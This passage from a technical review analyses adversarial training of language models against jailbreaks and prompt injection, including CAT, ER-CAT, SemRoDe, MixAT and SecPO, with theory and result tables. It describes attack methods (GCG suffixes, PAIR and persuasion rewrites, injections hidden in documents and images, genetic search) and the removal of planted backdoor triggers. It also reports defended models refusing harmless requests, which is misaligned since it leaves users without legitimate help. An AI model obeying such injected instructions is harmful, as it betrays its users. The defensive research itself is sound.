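On Mistral, WARDEN cut the success rate of attacks roughly in half with little downside. Zephyr with CAPO also improved, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests. The Mistral results show that a model can become considerably more robust without a larger radius, so two models trained with the same ε can differ in how well they are protected.

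### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings at its input. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early version by Stephen Casper and colleagues, in which the perturbation raises the ordinary training loss rather than targeting a particular harmful reply. In some cases, this version helped remove a text generator's response to hidden triggers that an attacker had planted in its training data.

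A radius chosen for embeddings cannot be reused unchanged in a hidden layer. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the typical length changes from layer to layer. If the vectors have length 1 at the input and 50 in a middle layer, an absolute radius of 0.1 is 10% of the length at the input but 0.2% in the middle layer. A relative radius would have to be a fraction of the average length at the layer being perturbed. Even then, a 10% perturbation might have different effects at the input and in the middle layer, because a perturbation in a later layer passes through less of the network before it reaches the output.

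## Why perturbing embeddings can protect against changes of text

Training chat models on perturbed embeddings makes attacks on their text input succeed less often. This is puzzling because an attacker who replaces a token usually moves its embedding far outside the ball of perturbations used in training.

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model. They derive an upper limit on the model's error when an attacker alters its inputs. Training with a larger perturbation radius for the embeddings lowers this limit.

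### Regression from examples in a prompt

The simplified model has to continue a pattern of numbers. Each prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input x with a label y, followed by a query without a label. The labels follow a hidden rule y = w·x, with w drawn at random for each prompt. If the examples are (1, 2) and (3, 6), then w is 2 and the right answer to the query 2 is 4. Working out a rule from the prompt alone is called in-context learning.

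The model is a linear transformer, which leaves out the nonlinear step that ordinary transformers use to weight the parts of a prompt. Its embedding matrix W turns an input x of d₀ numbers into an embedding Wx of d numbers, much as a chat model's embedding matrix turns one-hot vectors into token embeddings.

Fu and Wang use one radius for training and another for the attack. During training, the embedding of every example can move by up to ε. The attacker shifts the inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, before the model embeds them, and leaves the labels and the query unchanged. These altered examples represent the string of tokens that an attacker appends to a harmful request. If the inputs were one-hot vectors, replacing any token with a different one would shift the input by √2, or about 1.41.

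This form of attack comes from *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), which also analyses linear transformers. Here too, training on a weak attack protects against a stronger one, as the paper concludes that training on suffixes of length about √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. To defend against a suffix of 100 tokens, the training suffixes would need to be on the order of 10 tokens long.

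### The bound

Fu and Wang define the risk R as half the squared error under the worst permitted attack, averaged over prompts. Their result, with constants written as A and B, is

R ≤ A · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + B

The singular values σ₁ to σ_d of the trained embedding matrix measure how much it stretches inputs in each of d perpendicular directions, and σ_min is the smallest of these values.

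A stronger attack, with a larger M or ρ, raises the limit. A larger training radius ε lowers it, because ε appears only in the denominator. This is the central result because it connects ε, which measures changes to embeddings, to R, which measures errors caused by changes to inputs.

The proof appears to omit a factor of M from the attack term. The M labels and the M shifts each contribute a factor of M to the attack's effect, so the term should be M²ρ²/N². When the attacker shifts every example, the printed term becomes ρ²/N, which shrinks as the prompt gets longer, although a longer prompt does not weaken that attack. The correction does not change the role of ε.

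The next table shows how much of the first term remains at different radii if σ_min = 1 and the other singular values stay fixed.

| Training radius ε | Share of the first term that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9994% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 94.1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.9% |

At 0.05, the radius Fu and Wang use for real chat models, the limit hardly moves. But this short form of the bound leaves out constants that can have a large effect. In the full version, the denominator is (aσ_min² + Tε²)², where T is the sum of the variances of the input's entries and a depends on those variances and on the prompt's length. For 1,000 independent entries with variance 1 and a very long prompt, a is about 1 and T is 1,000, so a radius of 0.05 reduces the first term to 8% of its original size. Nobody has measured what T would be for a chat model, so the theory supports the direction of the effect but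 cannot show that 0.05 is a suitable radius.

### How a small ball affects distant points

The simplest case shows where the protection comes from. Suppose each input is a single number with variance 1, the embedding matrix is a single number σ, and the prompt is very long. Fu and Wang's solution for the trained model then reduces to

answer = k · ŵ · query, with k = σ² / (σ² + ε²)

Here ŵ, the average of x times y over the examples, estimates the hidden weight w. The value of k is 1 without perturbations in training and 0.5 with σ = 1 and ε = 1.

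An attacker who shifts the inputs changes ŵ, and the model multiplies that change by k, whatever its size. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so training that reduces the slope within a small ball also reduces it far outside. This explains why training on small perturbations can protect a linear model against large ones. It only suggests an explanation for chat models, because a curved function can be flat near the original embeddings and steep elsewhere.

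The flattening also changes correct answers. With k = 0.5, the model answers 2 instead of 4 in the example above. If the attacker can shift every example by ρ, the exact risk in this simple case is ½(1 − k + 0.80kρ)², where 0.80 is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

| Model, with σ = 1 | Risk without an attack | Risk at ρ = 0.5 | Risk at ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbations in training | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
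| ε = 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| ε = 1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training with a radius of 1 reduces the risk from the strong attack by a third but triples the risk from the weak one. The upper bound on the risk falls in both cases, so reducing the bound doesn't guarantee that the risk will fall.

### Weak points in the argument

The bound also doesn't measure whether the model is useful. In the proof, Fu and Wang drop a negative term that measures how well the model's answers agree with the correct ones. The rest measures the size of the answers, which a model can reduce by answering 0 to everything, much as a chat model can be robust by refusing every request. The constant B is T, twice the risk of a model that always answers 0, so the bound is never low enough to show that a model is better than one that has learned nothing.

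A further gap arises because Fu and Wang could not solve the original min-max problem, so they minimize a surrogate loss, an upper bound on the original loss that can be minimized exactly. The two losses can have different minima. In the one-number case, solving the original problem would leave k at 1 for any radius below about 1.25σ and reduce it to 0 above that, so the gradual trade-off in the formula for k comes from the surrogate.

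The solution also treats the embedding matrix as fixed, but the model trains that matrix too. With ε = 1, increasing σ from 1 to 10 raises k from 0.5 to 0.99 and lowers the surrogate loss from 1 to 0.02. Training can therefore remove most of the perturbation's effect by enlarging the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings to prevent this.

Freezing the embeddings would also block it. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) freeze them while training Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in sequence, so that a perturbation has the same meaning in every task. Their small adversarial perturbations, which were meant to reduce forgetting rather than resist jailbreaks, raised the model's average score from 55.2 to 55.9.

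The assumption that the model is linear is the hardest to justify for chat models, though there is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond linear models. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* tested linear transformers and transformers with the GPT-2 architecture on regression prompts. An attacker could make either kind give a chosen output. Adversarial training made transformers considerably more robust, and the robustness could extend to stronger attacks than those used in training. However, the experiments used numbers instead of language.

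The proof also requires the embeddings to have no more entries than the inputs (d ≤ d₀). This condition matters less, because one-hot vectors are usually much longer than embeddings.

### From the bound to ER-CAT

The bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore propose Embedding-Regularized Continuous Adversarial Training (ER-CAT), which adds a penalty to the CAT loss of Xhonneux and colleagues:

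β · [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²]

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. For singular values of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the sum in brackets is 14. If all three were 3, the sum would be 0.

Without perturbations, the fraction in the bound is (1 + 16 + 1,296)/1 = 1,313 for the uneven matrix and 3 for the even one. But most of this difference comes from a loose step in the proof. For independent inputs with variance 1 and a very long prompt, the quantity that the fraction is meant to limit is

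[σ₁² / (σ₁² + d₀ε²)]² + … + [σ_d² / (σ_d² + d₀ε²)]²

At ε = 0, this equals 3 for both matrices. At ε = 1 with d₀ = 3, it is 1.24 for the uneven matrix and 1.69 for the even one, so the even matrix is slightly worse. The evidence for ER-CAT therefore has to come from experiments.

### ER-CAT on six chat models

Fu and Wang trained the same six chat models with ER-CAT as with CAT, again at a radius of 0.05, which is apparently absolute. Their ten steps of 0.01 could cover a distance of 0.1, so the radius, not the step size, limits the perturbation.

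The table shows the average success rate of six attacks. Four append a string of tokens, and two rewrite the request or wrap it in a story. The win rate measures usefulness, as before.

| Model | Attack success, original | Attack success, CAT | Attack success, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
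| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

No model improved on both averages when ER-CAT replaced CAT. Vicuna and Mistral became much more useful but somewhat easier to attack, while Llama 2 and Qwen became more robust but slightly less useful. Llama 3 and Gemma got worse on both averages, and Llama 3's win rate fell by 16 points. Even after improving, Mistral's win rate was 62 points below that of the original model.

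Vicuna was less robust after ER-CAT than after CAT against all six attacks. PAIR's success rate, for example, was 7.8% after CAT and 16.0% after ER-CAT. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. When Fu and Wang counted an attack on a request as successful if any of five attempts worked, GCG's success rate was 31% after CAT and 34% after ER-CAT, compared with averages of 12.6% and 16.4% per attempt.

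The experiment does not show that the penalty caused the differences. Fu and Wang also changed α, the weight of the loss on perturbed harmful requests, from 0.5 for CAT to 0.1 for ER-CAT. A smaller weight puts more emphasis on ordinary conversations, which could by itself explain the higher win rates of Vicuna and Mistral. Running CAT with α = 0.1 would distinguish between the two explanations, but Fu and Wang do not report such a run.

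Fu and Wang's test of β also leaves the penalty's role uncertain. On Vicuna, increasing β from 0.2 to 1.0 produced win rates between 57% and 70% without a steady trend, all far above the 37% for CAT. They suggest that their optimizer, AdamW, cancels much of the change in β by rescaling the gradients. Alternatively, the penalty may matter little, and the lower α may account for most of the gain over CAT.

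ER-CAT did alter the embedding matrices as intended. It lowered the largest singular value, raised the smallest and changed the average by less than 2%. Fu and Wang acknowledge that the singular values may not have moved close enough together. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%, depending on the model.

They also varied the radius from 0 to 0.1 on Vicuna and Qwen. As the radius grew, CAT made Vicuna rapidly less useful, while ER-CAT kept a similar level of robustness with a smaller loss of usefulness. On Qwen, CAT was very sensitive to the radius, and ER-CAT was less sensitive. CAT and ER-CAT seem to have the same difference in α here, so these comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the penalty either.

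### Attacks that the theory leaves out

In the regression model, the attacker shifts some inputs by a limited distance and leaves the query unchanged, whereas real attackers can rewrite the whole request. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, report that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to requests written in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this to training sets that cover too little of what people might write. A model trained to be less sensitive to small changes around the requests in its training set may still fail to recognize the same request in a different form.

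Perturbing embeddings can also fail to help. *SecPO* (2026) tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model has been asked to process. The experiments inserted ten freely adjustable embeddings into the hidden instructions, scattered throughout, in a block between sentences, or at the end. None of the six configurations tested on Llama-3.1-8B did better than training on a fixed set of written attacks.

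## Training on real text instead: SemRoDe, MixAT and SecPO

An attack that rewrites text moves the embeddings by whatever distance the new words require. Researchers who train on such text do not have to choose a radius, and every training example is one an attacker could type. However, finding the new words can take hundreds of passes through a model. SemRoDe uses this kind of training for text classifiers, MixAT for jailbreaks of chat models, and SecPO for prompt injection. All three studies also tested embedding perturbations, with very different results.

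### SemRoDe: substitutions from an existing attack

Formento and colleagues thought word-pair displacements were too hard to predict to set a radius in advance, so their method, SemRoDe, takes the displacements from an existing attack such as TextFooler. The attack takes the words of a text in order of importance and tries up to 50 substitutes for each, looking for one that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. Altered texts must also meet the sentence-similarity threshold of 0.84. The researchers generate these texts once, in the first epoch, for a tenth of the training data. For MR, a set of short film reviews, this is 850 of 8,500 texts.

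The similarity threshold takes the place of a radius, but at its usual value it restricts the attack very little. Under TextFooler, an ordinarily trained BERT classifier was 40.4% accurate with a similarity threshold of 0.92, 14.0% with 0.83, and 13.6% with no threshold. The number of candidate substitutes per word had a much larger effect. Accuracy was 75.8% with one candidate, 33.8% with ten and 13.8% with 50. The perturbation's size therefore depends mainly on the list of substitutes, much as it depended on the number of steps for FreeLB++.

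### Pulling two sets of features together

SemRoDe minimizes

L = L_base + λ · MMD(H_original, H_altered)

L_base is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered texts. H_original and H_altered are sets of feature vectors. The model makes each vector by combining its final outputs for all the tokens of a text into 768 numbers, which it then passes to the classification layer. The setting λ controls how strongly training pulls the two sets together. The altered texts appear only in the second term, so training never uses their labels.

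MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. In its simplest form, it is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two sets. Suppose each feature vector has two numbers, with two original reviews at (1, 0) and (3, 2) and two altered ones at (0, 3) and (2, 3). The averages are (2, 1) and (1, 3), so the discrepancy is 1² + 2² = 5.

Two sets can have the same average and still differ. If the original features are at 0 and 2 on a line and both altered ones are at 1, the averages agree. Formento and colleagues specify a Gaussian kernel, which can detect such differences, although the final formula in their paper compares only averages. The kernel k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²) is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones, and the discrepancy becomes

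MMD = (average k within the originals) + (average k within the altered texts) − 2 × (average k between the two sets)

With σ = 1, the example gives 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35.

Lowering this number makes the representations that reach the classification layer more similar, as a group, for altered and ordinary reviews. It does not make each altered review resemble its own original, or even a review with the same label. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit the method's robustness.

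They also freeze the first 11 of BERT's 12 layers. Training therefore presumably leaves the word embeddings unchanged, so a substitution is as large afterward as before. Training with boxes, by contrast, gained much of its protection by moving substitutes closer together.

### Accuracy under attack

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler. For the three methods that train on altered texts, TextFooler also produced those texts.

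| Training | Film reviews, BERT | Film reviews, RoBERTa | AG News, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8% | 12.0% | 30.4% |
| Altered texts added as extra examples | 11.8% | 21.4% | 51.6% |
| Separate loss on the altered texts | 18.4% | 21.0% | 58.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 16.4% | 20.0% | 52.8% |
| SemRoDe | 39.0% | 54.8% | 69.4% |

SemRoDe barely changed accuracy on unaltered film reviews, which went from 86.0% to 85.8% for BERT and from 89.6% to 88.8% for RoBERTa.

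Realistic displacements are not enough by themselves. Adding altered texts to the training data gave BERT no protection on film reviews, although those texts contained the kind of perturbation that the attack produces. The loss also matters, including how it measures the gap between the two sets of features. Accuracy on film reviews was 8.0% with a plain ℓ2 distance, 21.0% when training matched the covariances of the features, and 28.6% with optimal transport, which measures how much movement it takes to turn one set into the other. If these versions also used frozen layers, freezing cannot explain the 39.0% for MMD.

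The gap between SemRoDe and a well-trained embedding method may be smaller than the 39.0% against 16.4% measured on film reviews. Film reviews are an unfavourable case for FreeLB++. On AG News, it raised accuracy by 22 points to 52.8%, close to the 51.5% that Li and colleagues had measured. Training in the film-review comparison also stopped after seven epochs, while Yang and colleagues found that classifiers trained on perturbed embeddings keep getting more robust for at least 30 epochs.

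SemRoDe also trains in about a quarter of the time that FreeLB++ needs. Including the search for substitutions, that is 3.4 times as long as ordinary training.

### Substitutes that the model has not seen

Formento and colleagues tested protection against an unfamiliar synonym list by training BERT on substitutes from four sources and attacking each model with substitutes from all four. The table shows accuracy on film reviews.

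| Substitutes in training | Attack with WordNet | Attack with BERT's predictions | Attack with counter-fitted vectors | Attack with GloVe vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| WordNet | 37.0% | 45.8% | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| BERT's predictions | 38.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% | 29.4% |
| Counter-fitted vectors | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |
| GloVe vectors | 37.4% | 47.6% | 39.4% | 28.8% |

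The source of the substitutes used in training hardly matters here. WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors share only 1.6% of their substitutes for an average word, so the model cannot have just memorized particular replacements. The result does not hold on AG News, where a model trained on WordNet substitutes was 45.0% accurate against WordNet attacks, compared with 56.2% for ordinary training.

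The protection depends more on how the attacker searches. All the attacks in the table rank the words and then replace them in order. Against an ordinary greedy search, which doesn't rank the words in advance, accuracy on film reviews was 27.4% with SemRoDe and 10.2% without it. Against an attack that inserts punctuation, which wasn't used in training, accuracy was 51.0% with SemRoDe and 36.0% without it.

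Formento and colleagues ran each experiment once, on 500 test texts. At an accuracy of 39%, the sampling error is about 4 points either way, so chance could explain the small differences between the four sources but not the lead over FreeLB++. The researchers don't expect SemRoDe to protect against perturbed embeddings, which aren't used in training, but they assume that attackers can only submit text.

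### MixAT: a ball around a rewritten request

For chat models, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combine rewritten requests with the embedding perturbations of CAT, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues. A language model first rewrites a harmful request using one of 40 persuasion strategies. Ten gradient steps then perturb the embeddings of the rewritten request. The permitted inputs are

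{ embeddings of x′ + δ : x′ is a rewritten version of x, ‖δ‖2 ≤ ε }

By default, half of the training batches contain rewritten requests and half contain the original ones, all with perturbations. The perturbation radius is 0.075, which is presumably 7.5% of the average embedding length, since the other settings follow CAT. The radius limits only how far the perturbation can move from each text's embeddings, while the rewriting can move the input any distance and change the number of tokens. The method doesn't need to subtract the original embeddings from the new ones, so it doesn't matter that their shapes differ.

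Dékány and colleagues compared this design with each half alone. They attacked every model in seven ways, including plain harmful requests, and counted the model as failing on a request if any of the seven worked. They used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests, to measure how often each model refused unnecessarily.

| Model | Broken, embeddings only | Broken, text only | Broken, MixAT | Harmless answered, embeddings only | Harmless answered, text only | Harmless answered, MixAT |
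|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 50.0% | 94.0% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.0% | 100% | 52.5% | 68.8% | 85.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 48.4% | 84.4% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 82.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 52.4% | 71.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 100% | 7.5% | 42.0% | 92.0% | 47.2% |

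The original models were broken on 90% to 100% of the harmful requests and answered 94% to 99% of the harmless ones.

Each half of MixAT's training leaves a different weakness when used alone. On Zephyr, training on embeddings alone reduced the success rate of GCG, which appends a string of tokens, to 12.5%, but PAIR, which rewrites requests, still succeeded 55% of the time. After training on rewritten text alone, PAIR succeeded 15% of the time and GCG 55%. MixAT reduced PAIR's success rate to 0% and left GCG's at 12.5%. Adding rewritten requests did not consistently improve protection against GCG. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 22.5% of the time against MixAT and 7.5% against CAT.

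### What the small ball adds to real text

The clearest evidence that the embedding perturbations help comes from a version of MixAT in which every batch contains rewritten requests. It differs from text-only training mainly by also perturbing the embeddings within a small ball around each text. On Zephyr, adding these perturbations reduced the share of broken requests from 77.5% to 12.5% and GCG's success rate from 55% to 2.5%. The model still answered 93.6% of the harmless requests, compared with 94.0% without the perturbations.

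That last figure may be partly luck. When Dékány and colleagues trained the default version of MixAT three times with different random seeds, the share of harmless requests answered ranged from 62.8% to 88.4%, while the share of broken requests was 12.5% each time.

Where the ball is centered also matters. In a variant called DualAT, each batch contains either rewritten requests without perturbations or original requests with them. Averaged over nine mixing ratios from 10% to 90%, attacks succeeded on 38% of requests against DualAT and 14% against MixAT. Both methods train on the same kinds of rewriting and perturbation, so much of the protection must come from perturbing the rewritten requests.

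These percentages come from only 40 harmful requests, and the attacks are partly random. Three rounds of attacks on the same CAT model succeeded on 70%, 40% and 55% of the requests, while three rounds on MixAT succeeded on 12.5%, 17.5% and 15%. A larger test used 240 requests but left out two attacks that needed the most computation or relied on human-written prompts. In that test, attacks succeeded on 56.2% of requests for CAT and 6.7% for MixAT. The large gap therefore seems real, although its exact size is uncertain.

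Zhang and colleagues later tested the released MixAT models with four kinds of attack and found average success rates of 1.25% on Zephyr and 3.1% on Llama 3. The rates for the released CAT models were 5% and 1.25%, so MixAT was better only on Zephyr. However, none of the four attacks used a language model to rewrite requests, and MixAT's main advantage is against attacks that do. Adding the weights of WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' own method, reduced MixAT's rates to 0% and 1.25%.

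### The cost of MixAT

MixAT is cheaper than CAT, partly because it trains for two epochs instead of five, although each training step takes about 50% longer. Dékány and colleagues estimated that training Zephyr cost $11.20 with MixAT, $20.00 with CAT and $8.90 with text alone. When CAT was also trained for two epochs, it was less robust than MixAT, and attacks succeeded on 75% of the requests.

Adding a small number of GCG strings to MixAT's training data lowered the share of broken requests from 15% to 7.5% on Zephyr and from 25% to 15% on Llama 3. But searching for those strings increased the computation needed for training about eightfold. Embedding perturbations thus provide much of the protection against GCG with much less computation.

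The larger drawback is that the models refuse more harmless requests. Four of the six MixAT models in the table refused more of them than their CAT counterparts, and all six refused more than their text-only counterparts. Answers also got worse. Qwen2.5-14B's score on the conversation test MT-Bench, rescaled to 100, fell from 85.3 to 62.3 with MixAT and to 71.8 with either CAT or text-only training alone. Its score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell by only 2 points. Dékány and colleagues used the same radius for every model, so their results do not show whether a smaller radius would keep most of the protection with fewer refusals.

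### SecPO: searching for better injections

A model that resists prompt injection carries out the user's task and ignores instructions hidden in the documents, emails or web pages it reads. Earlier defences trained models on injections from fixed templates. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to produce one reply rather than another.

Let r be how many times as likely the correct reply is as the hijacked one, and let r₀ be the same ratio under the original, undefended model. DPO minimizes

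−log σ(β (ln r − ln r₀))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a setting. DPO calculates both ratios on the injected text. *SecPO* calculates r₀ on the text without the injection, because the undefended model behaves properly there.

Suppose the undefended model gives the hijacked reply 9 times the probability of the correct one when the injection is present, and the correct reply 99 times the probability of the hijacked one when it is absent. The model in training gives both replies equal probability, so r = 1. With β = 0.1, the weight on this example's gradient is 0.45 under DPO and 0.61 under SecPO. SecPO therefore gives more weight than DPO to examples in which the injection changed which reply the undefended model found more probable. Xhonneux and colleagues similarly gave the frozen copy an unperturbed request in CAPO, but did so to keep training stable.

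The second change is to the injections. For each training example, one language model proposes eight candidate injections, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores the responses. This repeats for 30 rounds, or 240 attempts in total, and the model then trains on the most successful injection. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips. The researchers then reused the injections to train Qwen3.6-27B without another search.

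They tested both models with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising injections. The search made up to 800 attempts on each of 1,024 examples, and it counted as successful on an example if any attempt worked.

| Training | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed injections, DPO | 89.1% | 93.7% |
| Searched injections, DPO | 29.2% | 60.9% |
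| Searched injections, SecPO | 12.3% | 13.3% |

Average scores on six tests of ordinary usefulness changed by less than one point. The injection test used a different search from the one used in training, so the protection extends to a new way of finding injections. It also extended to instructions written on images. Three versions of this attack succeeded against the undefended Qwen model 80% to 100% of the time but never against the SecPO model, which was trained only on text. The instructions were legible, so this result doesn't show whether the model resists small changes to pixels.

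### Six variants with embedding perturbations

Before choosing a search over text, the SecPO researchers tried a search over embeddings, which needs less compute, on Llama-3.1-8B. They inserted ten embeddings into each injection, initially those of common words such as "the" and "of". An optimizer adjusted these embeddings for five or ten steps to make the hijacked reply more likely, and the researchers then trained the model on the result with DPO. They also used DPO to train a comparison model on fixed textual injections. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

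| Position of the ten embeddings | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed text only | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Scattered through the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Scattered through the injection | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between two sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between two sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| At the end | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
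| At the end | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

The paper states no radius and no projection, but the optimizer's settings still limit the movement. AdamW moves each entry by roughly its learning rate per step, here 0.0005, as long as the gradient keeps its sign. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per embedding, so ten steps can move an inserted embedding by about

10 × 0.0005 × √4,096 = 0.32

and five steps by half as much. What fraction of the embedding's length this represents depends on the lengths of the ten common words' embeddings, which the paper does not give.

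Doubling the number of steps reduced attack success at all three positions but also lowered the scores on both tests of usefulness. A larger radius had a similar effect on other models. Unlike CAT, this training had no separate loss on ordinary conversations, which may have made the drop in usefulness worse.

None of the six embedding-training settings did better than training on fixed text, but the test used only six fixed templates, so this is weak evidence about attacks that adapt to the model. The model trained on fixed text failed in 1.8% of cases on these templates, yet the genetic search succeeded against it 89.1% of the time. The researchers report no such search against the six embedding-trained models.

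The smallest gap, between 1.8% and 2.2%, is also hard to interpret. With 9,160 test examples, those rates are about 165 and 202 successful attacks. Training the same model again with another random seed could produce a difference of that size.

### Substitute, supplement or no help

The three studies used embedding perturbations in different ways, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Formento and colleagues compared FreeLB++ alone with real substitutions alone, but did not test the two together. Their results support replacing embedding perturbations with real text when training classifiers, at least against attacks that swap words.

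MixAT uses embedding perturbations to supplement rewritten requests. Rewriting moves the text far from the original request, and the perturbation covers the area around the rewritten version. Every token can move, and the starting text is often already a successful attack. In the SecPO experiment, the injection came from a fixed template and only the ten inserted embeddings could move, so five or ten steps may have been too few to turn a weak injection into a strong one. This may partly explain why the perturbations helped in MixAT but not in the SecPO experiment, though the tasks, losses and tests also differ.

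The case for a supplement also depends on how much work it takes to generate real text, and so on how long a set of attacks remains useful as the model changes. Formento and colleagues generated new substitutions in every epoch and found no significant improvement over generating them once. MixAT did clearly worse when attacks were computed only against the original model, with the share of broken requests rising from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3. Training on SecPO's saved injections still protected a different, larger model. Saved text can work well, but perturbations may need recomputing because they depend more closely on the current model's gradients. The MixAT experiment cannot confirm this because it froze the rewritten requests and the perturbations together.

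A more direct test for prompt injection would train a model on SecPO's searched injections, with the embeddings of all their tokens perturbed within a stated relative radius, and then attack it with the genetic search. If attack success fell below 12.3% without extra refusals, embedding perturbations would be a useful supplement for prompt injection too.
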